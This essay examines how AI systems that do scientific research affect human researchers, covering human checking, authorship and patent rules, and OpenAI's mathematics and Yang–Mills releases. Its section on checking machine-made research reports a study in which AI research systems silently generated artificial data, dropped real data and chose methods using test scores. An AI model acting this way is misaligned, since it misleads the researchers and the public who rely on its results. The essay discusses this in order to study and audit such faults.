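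This doesn't mean that anyone will pay her a living wage. If the system costs $2 an hour, the six minutes that she saves are worth 20 cents. A laboratory that can rent more AI time has no reason to pay her more than that for an hour's work. The value of her hour changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Value of her hour of checking |
|---|---|
| None | 20 cents |
| A shortage of chips raises the price of AI time to $200 an hour | $20 |
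| The system becomes ten times faster at both tasks for the same price | 2 cents |
| The system needs three minutes to prepare the work for her | 10 cents |
| The system needs more than six minutes to prepare the work for her | Less than nothing |

The situation in the last row could easily arise in mathematics. An AI system might need far longer to make a long proof readable for a mathematician than to check it itself. A laboratory would then save money by leaving her out, even though she still has a comparative advantage in checking. The third row shows that progress in AI can lower her pay without changing which job she should do. She would also have little bargaining power, because the laboratory could replace an hour of her work for 20 cents.

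A researcher is better off if a machine can't replace her work at any price. Her pay then depends on what the result is worth and how many other people could do the work. For example, cell biology still needs people to look after cell cultures, but many people can learn to do this, so they can be essential as a group without any of them being well paid.

### Experiments, patients and local knowledge

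Laboratories and trial volunteers are already scarce, and Google DeepMind argues that the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most disciplines. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* divides biomedical research into nine tasks, and only one of them, running experiments, is physical. People could still have work in the laboratory running experiments after AI systems can do the other eight tasks.

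Robots have been able to do some experimental work for years. According to *Representation of research hypotheses*, the robot scientist Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day. But Adam was a room full of equipment designed for a narrow range of experiments. A human experimenter can switch between kinds of work and improvise, as the Robin team did when it replaced photoreceptor fragments with beads. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, concedes that they suit only some fields, cost a lot and are at an early stage. Robots will therefore probably take over the repetitive experiments first and leave the unusual ones to people.

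Some delays will slow research without giving anyone more to do. Cells take time to grow whether a technician or a robot feeds them, and a scientist isn't contributing while she waits. A slow experiment protects her job only if it also requires her manual work or judgement.

Medical research also needs patients. Gottweis and colleagues stress that success in cell cultures doesn't guarantee success in people, whose bodies may absorb a drug poorly or react badly to it. Co-Scientist could suggest which patients should try a drug first. It proposed binimetinib, one of the leukaemia drugs, for frail patients because the way the body breaks it down avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal medicines. But somebody would still have to find those patients, explain the risks and notice if any became ill.

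Automation has a similar limit in field research. An ecologist who wants to sample a lake may first have to win the trust of the people who fish there, which a drone can't do even if it can collect the water. How long people keep these roles depends less on robotics than on whether patients and communities will accept an AI system instead of a person. Many may insist on a person for decades. Others might prefer an AI system that answers their questions at any hour, and then the role could disappear quickly.

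Local knowledge may be easier to automate. A scientist learns through years of practice how to get a particular cell line to grow, and AI models lack this craft. But Google DeepMind describes how researchers now write parts of it into "skills", instruction files that tell an agent how to do a task. Laboratories can also give agents old lab notebooks. Each time a scientist gives an agent her knowledge of a task, her colleagues need her a little less for it. She stays useful only if changes in equipment and materials keep giving her something new to learn.

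People also know about failures that nobody published. Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has little access to negative results. A technician who remembers that a promising compound killed the cells last year could save the team a month. Publishing such failures would help other researchers but make the technician's memory less useful.

### Checking research that machines have done

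Checking seems a safe job for people because automated research can contain errors that its authors, human or machine, don't report. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave two research systems an invented classification problem that was very unlikely to have been in their training data. One system, Agent Laboratory, had to choose four of 20 datasets to test its method on. Across 1,000 runs, more than 80 per cent of its choices were among the first four on the list. Both systems also sometimes generated artificial data or dropped part of the real data without disclosing it in their papers.

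The most serious fault was in how the systems picked which result to report. Researchers should choose a method using one set of data and test it on another, because a method chosen for its test score may have scored well by luck. Both systems looked at the test scores while choosing. When the researchers reversed those scores and changed nothing else, Agent Laboratory's chance of picking the method that had done best before the test fell from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent.

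Someone who read only the finished paper would probably miss this. Luo and colleagues built an AI auditor to look for such faults. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, little better than chance, and 81.5 per cent when it also had the code and the records of each step. They did not test human readers, but a person with only the paper would lack the same information. The two systems were also older and open-source. Kirgis and colleagues checked their own agents' records and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

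So machines can also take over part of the checking if people give them the records, but human checkers would still have a lot to do. Suppose an auditor catches 80 per cent of flawed projects and wrongly flags 15 per cent of sound ones, which would give it a score close to the one Luo and colleagues measured. If 100 of 1,000 projects are flawed, it flags 80 of them and 135 sound ones. A human checker would have to separate the two groups. To find any of the 20 flawed projects the auditor missed, she would also have to check some of those it had cleared. She would need to watch for new kinds of fault too, because the auditor followed rules that people had written for known faults.

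A better auditor would shrink both groups and leave her less to do. Her independence might remain a reason to employ her for longer, since an auditor built on the same model as the research system could miss the same errors. But another company's model might provide some of that independence for much less money.

Having a person check a paper is already expensive compared with generating it with AI. Zhu and Wang put the cost of running their system at $0.80 to $1.50 per paper. If an economist earning $40 an hour needs two hours to check one of these papers, the check costs $80, more than fifty times as much as generating the paper. A health ministry should be willing to pay that before basing a national policy on the result. A journal with a thousand such papers would need $80,000, and may decide to publish them without human checks.

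## Rules and institutions that could protect human agency

Even if a journal can't check every paper, it can require a named person to answer for each one it publishes. Most journals now have such a rule. In early 2023 a handful of papers listed ChatGPT as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, soon said that chatbots can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the accuracy and originality of the work. Under its rules, an author has to contribute substantially to the research, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to answer for it.

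### Authors who can answer for the work

In mathematics, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also reserves credit and responsibility for humans. It recommends that every paper include a section on the tools and computing resources used, and that authors state when they can't trace where an idea came from. Branas and Levine proposed broader norms in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. As Heidari and Mohseni summarise them, research questions and final judgements about evidence should come from humans.

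Authorship rules mainly protect direction, because they keep somebody accountable for what a paper claims. Branas and Levine's norms would also protect contribution, by requiring people to supply the questions. But outsiders can't tell whether a scientist's question came from a list an AI system generated.

Even rules that require only a sentence of disclosure have had little effect. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that about 70 per cent of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, usually one requiring disclosure. They searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed any use of AI. The use of AI writing tools grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

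Rules are easier to enforce when breaches leave evidence. Jimenez and colleagues note that the preprint server arXiv has publicised sanctions after large numbers of invented citations appeared in papers. Anyone can detect an invented citation by looking up the reference.

Naming a person as responsible for a piece of work makes that person accountable only if they can explain and correct it. Suppose a doctor publishes an AI system's analysis of a drug trial, and a reader notices that the patients who dropped out are missing from the figures. If the doctor understands the analysis, she can say whether leaving them out was a mistake, check whether the drug still looks effective, and correct the paper. Otherwise she can only forward the question to the system and pass on its reply. The journal could punish her, which might make her more careful next time, but readers would still not know whether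 to trust the result.

The rules can also leave a correct result without an eligible author. OpenAI's staff obtained the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture from a routine evaluation, and running one would hardly count as a substantial contribution under the medical editors' rules. The model can't be an author either. A journal that applied the rules strictly would have to reject the paper or list someone who had done very little as its author.

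Some medical journals already ask for a *guarantor*, who accepts responsibility for a whole paper. A guarantor of a machine-made proof would need to learn it well enough to give a talk and take questions, but she wouldn't need to pretend that she had found it. Other mathematicians could easily check whether she understood it.

### Inventors who had the idea

A patent requires a person who invented the thing, not just someone who can answer for it. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this rule in several countries by naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act uses the word "individual" for the inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in December 2023, and also held that owning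 DABUS gave Thaler no right to patent what it produced. The judges remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool.

In US law, inventing means *conception*, which happens when the inventor forms in their mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A goal isn't enough, so someone who only wants a drug that blocks a certain enzyme hasn't conceived one. For a new chemical, courts have generally expected the inventor to know its structure and a way to make it.

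The US Patent and Trademark Office has changed its guidance on who counts as an inventor when AI is involved. In February 2024 it said that a person must have contributed significantly to the invention, applying a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. It warned that recognising the value of an AI system's output didn't by itself make someone an inventor. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or databases, applying the ordinary standard of conception when one person works with them. Applicants still can't name an AI system as an inventor. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, and the office can replace it again without asking Congress.

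#### A molecule that nobody thought of

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in lung scarring. The system returns one structure and a recipe for making it. She makes the compound, it works in cells, and her company wants to patent it.

Suppose an AI system gives a researcher the structure of a new invention and a recipe for making it. To apply for a patent as the inventor, she has to sign a declaration that she believes she is one, and a knowingly false declaration is a crime. Her lawyer could argue that she conceived the invention when she read the structure and understood how to make and use it. A rival could reply that the AI had told her the answer. If a colleague had emailed her the same structure and recipe, the colleague would be the inventor. Treating AI as a tool doesn't settle the dispute, because an ordinary laboratory instrument doesn't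 give its user a complete invention.

If she decides that she conceived nothing, the company has to give up the patent. Secrecy won't help much, because regulators need to know what is in a medicine and competitors can analyse it. Drug regulators might still give the company a few years of protection. In the United States, a new active ingredient can get five years of exclusivity that doesn't depend on who invented it.

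Companies have a strong financial incentive to claim that a person conceived a drug even when no one did. Suppose the patent would be worth $400 million and a rival has a one in five chance of overturning it in court because no human conceived the drug. Claiming human conception is then worth $320 million on average, before legal costs. Even if the rival had a nine in ten chance, the claim would be worth $40 million, whereas admitting that no human conceived the drug would get the company no patent. The chemist would sign the declaration, but most of the money would go to the company.

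She also has a more honest option. She could notice that the body would break the molecule down too quickly, redesign part of it and apply for a patent on her version. If the change was her idea and it made a better drug, the rule would have encouraged her to contribute. But she might make a trivial change just to have something to claim.

The Patent Office usually can't tell these cases apart, because it presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors and doesn't routinely inspect their conversations with an AI system. A court may order a company to produce its laboratory notebooks and prompts, but only after somebody sues, which is unlikely unless the patent is valuable. A company's own advertising can also be evidence against it. Insilico Medicine advertises that its AI tools designed the molecule for its lung drug, but any US patent on that molecule has to name human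 inventors who conceived it.

The rule that an invention can be patented only if a human conceived it gives companies a reason to keep employing inventive chemists, but a stronger reason to exaggerate those chemists' contributions in their records. Legislators could reduce this exaggeration by allowing patents on inventions that no human conceived, perhaps for a shorter term. Records would then be more accurate, but companies would lose whatever reason the current rule gives them to involve people.

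### What mathematicians asked of OpenAI

Patents give mathematicians no leverage because nobody can patent a theorem, so in September 2026 they had to rely on advice instead. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported on 21 September that a model the company had begun training less than a month earlier had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

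OpenAI had approached some outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, members accept no payment for the work, will advise any AI company whose models matter to mathematics, and have no power over a company's decisions.

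AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, after more than 600 people answered its request for views. AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue to do so.

If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants her to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should publish it as soon as possible and pay for the effort to understand it. Existing non-profit institutions, not the company or the group, should decide who gets the money. The group also wants a company that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve, so that readers don't see only the successes.

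The advice mainly protects understanding. The request to stop testing would also protect direction and contribution, because mathematicians would have more say in which problems are solved next and more chance to solve them themselves.

A week later OpenAI released its 722 papers and said the group's advice had guided it. The table compares the advice with what the company did then and later in October.

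| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Continued |
| Release results as soon as possible | Published the 722 papers within a week of the advice, but held back its Yang–Mills proof |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Summarised how the model reached ten of the results and gave an average time of three hours |
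| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied computer-checked proofs for just under half of the papers |
| Use scholarly repositories that no AI company controls | Posted its late-October manuscripts on GitHub, a site mainly for sharing code |
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas before release | Left the crediting of some October results to outside experts |

The Czech broadcaster ČT24, drawing on the *New York Times*, reports the ten summaries and the three-hour average. It also quotes OpenAI's research head, Dan Roberts, as saying that testing internal models is important for building better tools and that the proofs are a by-product. This doesn't explain why OpenAI has to test its models on problems that other people are trying to solve. The company could instead use questions that researchers have answered but not yet published, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their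 two papers.

OpenAI may have another reason to prefer mathematics. The Leiden working group points out that computers can check formal proofs without human help, which gives companies an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training general-purpose models. A company that stopped this work would therefore lose that feedback as well as some publicity.

The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), accuses OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise. AGMAI reacted more mildly, calling the release a beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion. The advice probably affected how OpenAI published its results, since the company cited it and followed parts of it, but it didn't change whether OpenAI produced them. A company can follow the easier recommendations, thank the group, and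 continue the practice the group opposed most.

### The shepherds and the Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI tried a different approach. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its models' manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company simply published the mathematics and left the release of the physics to five physicists. It published the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis while a group that includes the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis prepared explanations.

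OpenAI says it will seek no academic credit for these discoveries. The experts get credit for what they write, and they must make sure that the results credit earlier researchers. AGMAI had asked companies to search for earlier work themselves instead of leaving it to mathematicians afterwards. Giving up credit is generous in one way, but it leaves the original manuscripts with no author who has promised to answer for them.

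The physics results included a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists already use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the proof is meant to give it a firm mathematical foundation. Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician and long-standing critic of hype in theoretical physics, quotes OpenAI's dates in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The models had written the proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. Woit also reports that AGMAI called for the details to be released immediately. The written proof came out on 25 November, eleven weeks after the models produced it.

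The committee led by the physicist David Gross first checked that the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. In their 3 November update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) promised to announce every release a day ahead and attached their rules of procedure. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of code. They kept back the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

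By 25 November the committee had given in to criticism and released everything it had, marking the parts it hadn't assessed. In the accompanying statement, Douglas and colleagues still defend a short, fixed delay. They report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that the manuscript didn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on. The review was useful because Lean could not have revealed either problem.

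The review may not have required secrecy. Woit observes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that other groups were using AI agents to derive written explanations from the code within hours of its release. Many people could have looked for the same faults if OpenAI had published everything in October.

Secrecy also protected OpenAI's announcement from criticism. The company had claimed "a unified completion of the Standard Model", which is physicists' theory of the known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says the released construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model, partly because it lacks the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. He also denies that the Yang–Mills proof settles the existence half of the Millennium problem, since the official description accepts a weak form of existence only if the proof also establishes further properties. The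 committee judged that the proof does show existence, and its opinion carries weight because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Witten. But outsiders could not test either side's case until the release.

The committee compared its delay to the few days that arXiv's moderators take to examine a submission. A commenter on Woit's blog replied that arXiv doesn't publish extraordinary titles and abstracts while withholding the papers. The commenter's comparison is better because a private check before any announcement delays the claim along with its evidence, while OpenAI let the claim circulate for a month without the evidence.

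Douglas and colleagues concede that the people who apply a policy of delay shouldn't be the ones who set it. They want physicists to decide the policy openly, preferably through a professional society, and won't delay any more releases until that happens. OpenAI chose the five shepherds, though AGMAI had said that companies shouldn't direct how people come to understand their results. Although the shepherds showed some independence by publishing faults in the company's work, for a month they decided when everyone else could start trying to understand the proof.

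Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has made researchers wait. Scientific American reports that the company took more than a year to publish, in a peer-reviewed journal, the methods behind AlphaProof, a system that had solved three competition problems in 2024. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October 2026, mathematicians complained that AI companies weren't keeping their promises to be more transparent, according to Hindustan Times.

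### Conditions on grants and degrees

Universities and public funders can set conditions for the people they pay and teach, though they can't tell OpenAI what to release. A funder could require an *AI-use plan*, in which applicants state which tasks they will delegate to AI and which skills the team will keep. If applicants proposing a study of ripasudil stated that two team members would be able to sort cells without AI, the funder could ask those members to demonstrate it halfway through the grant. This requirement would protect understanding, and especially capability retention.

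Without such a demonstration, applicants could copy a standard paragraph and forget about it. Experience with data sharing is discouraging. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues (2022) asked for the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose researchers had said they would share it on request. They received data for only 122, about 7 per cent. A plan is worth more if a later payment depends on whether the team followed it.

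The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research are not legally binding. The first edition, in March 2024, told researchers that they remain responsible for their results, asked them to be open about their use of AI and advised against relying on it substantially in sensitive work such as peer review. A fourth edition followed in October 2026. Heidari and Mohseni say that the guidelines are based mainly on research integrity. A scientist could follow rules of that kind and still leave all the work to AI, provided they disclosed it.

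Supervisors can set stricter conditions for students. Rivera's *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026) requires the doctoral students he supervises at Purdue University to disclose whether and how they use AI. He thinks students need mathematical maturity to evaluate an AI system's output, and that they develop it by being confused, following dead ends and finding their own way out. The rule relies on students' honesty, but a supervisor who meets a student every week is more likely than a journal editor to notice a false disclosure.

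An oral examination is much harder to evade. Examiners can change an assumption and ask what would happen to the proof. A student who let AI do the work but then learned it thoroughly would pass, which is fine if the aim is understanding. If a university also wants to know whether she can do research unaided, it has to watch her try a new problem, and a two-hour examination is too short for a hard one. Examinations protect only the skills that examiners still have, so examiners would need to keep testing themselves.

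Graduates would have more reason to use these skills if departments counted clear explanations of machine-made proofs as research when hiring and promoting. This would protect both understanding and participation, because people could make a living from difficult mathematics even when machines found most of the answers. But applicants might submit explanations written by AI, and a department that counted pages would receive many of them. It could instead ask whether other people had used an explanation to teach a course, find an error or extend the result.

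### Models and computers that the public controls

Somebody has to decide which problems get time on the most powerful computers. The Leiden Declaration calls for public computing infrastructure, and for research laboratories that study automated mathematics without depending on industry for money or management. A public laboratory could give time on its machines to subjects that companies neglect, such as soil ecology or rare diseases. Researchers could also inspect its models and keep using them if a company changed its terms.

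Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build a large language model. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, code and details of its training data. This suggests that public models can be open, but not that they can keep up with OpenAI's. A service that a government calls public could still fail to protect human agency if it runs on a closed model rented from a company, or if a minister sets its priorities as narrowly as a company would.

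A cheaper alternative is to give researchers access to frontier models. According to the mathematician Capucci (2026), AGMAI's advice suggests that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to these models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced on its *Science* page that 200,000 researchers worldwide would get free access to its frontier models, which is roughly one researcher in 45 by UNESCO's 2018 count.

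Free access helps people contribute and take part, but it gives them less control than a public computer would. OpenAI decides who qualifies, what its models refuse to do and when the offer ends. It can also keep its newest model to itself, and its September and October results all came from models that nobody outside the company could use.

### Is there a right to discover?

A legal right to take part in science could oblige governments to provide some of these things. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, recognises everyone's right to take part in cultural life and to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also requires governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. On a narrow reading, the article guarantees non-scientists only the benefits, so governments would meet their duty to non-scientists if machines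 cured every disease and everyone got the medicine.

The UN committee that monitors the treaty rejected that reading in General Comment No. 25 (2020). It reasoned that science is part of cultural life, so everyone has a right "to take part in scientific progress and in decisions concerning its direction". The right covers doing research as well as receiving its products, and is not limited to professional scientists.

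The right to take part in science doesn't guarantee anyone a discovery. A government that barred women from laboratories would violate the right, because it would stop them from taking part. OpenAI didn't stop a mathematician from taking part when it proved her conjecture before she did, since she can go on studying the problem. To guarantee that her work would be needed, a government would have to stop everyone else, human or machine, from solving it. The right to take part in cultural life similarly lets people write novels without guaranteeing them readers.

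The article therefore supports participation and direction much better than contribution. It gives people grounds to demand public computing if they can't do research in their field without it. It also supports including patients and other citizens when governments set research priorities, though a ministry could evade this by consulting them after it had already decided.

Enforcement is weak. The treaty binds only the governments that have ratified it, and the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The committee's general comments are authoritative but not binding, even on governments that have ratified the treaty. Individuals can complain to the committee only if their country has accepted that procedure. In 2019 the committee upheld an Italian couple's complaint about fertility treatment under the right to health, but declared inadmissible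 their claim that Italy had violated Article 15 by preventing them from donating embryos to research.

### Which rules can bind the companies

The next table compares the measures by who has to comply and what an outsider can find out.

| Measure | Who has to comply | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorship | Researchers who want to publish in journals | Whether an author can explain the work, but rarely who or what did it |
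| Human inventorship | Anyone who wants a patent | Notebooks and prompts, usually only after a lawsuit |
| AGMAI's advice | Nobody | What a company publishes, but not the tests it keeps secret |
| AI-use plans | Researchers with grants from funders that require them | Whether the team still has the promised skills, if the funder tests them |
| Oral examinations | Students | What a student understands and can do in the room |
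| Credit for explanations | Universities that adopt it | Whether other people can use the explanation |
| Public computing | The public bodies that run it | Who gets computing time, and for which questions |
| The right to take part in science | Governments that have ratified the treaty | Laws and spending |

Oral examinations provide the most reliable evidence, but the people they apply to have very little power over what AI companies do. Patent law is the only measure in the table that can cost such a company a lot of money, and it doesn't cover theorems. Authorship rules do little to constrain companies that don't need journals.

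Governments could regulate the companies directly, as the Leiden working group wants. A ban on testing closed models on open problems would protect human agency more than any measure in the table. But inspectors would need to see what a company was running on its own computers, and the company could describe work on a famous conjecture as a routine test.

A narrower law could require any company that publicly announces a scientific result to publish the evidence the same day, with an exception for dangerous findings. This would be easier to enforce because the announcement would be public, so anyone could check whether the company had complied. It would have prevented OpenAI from advertising a proof for a month while only five outsiders could read it. It would not have stopped the company from looking for the proof or keeping it secret.
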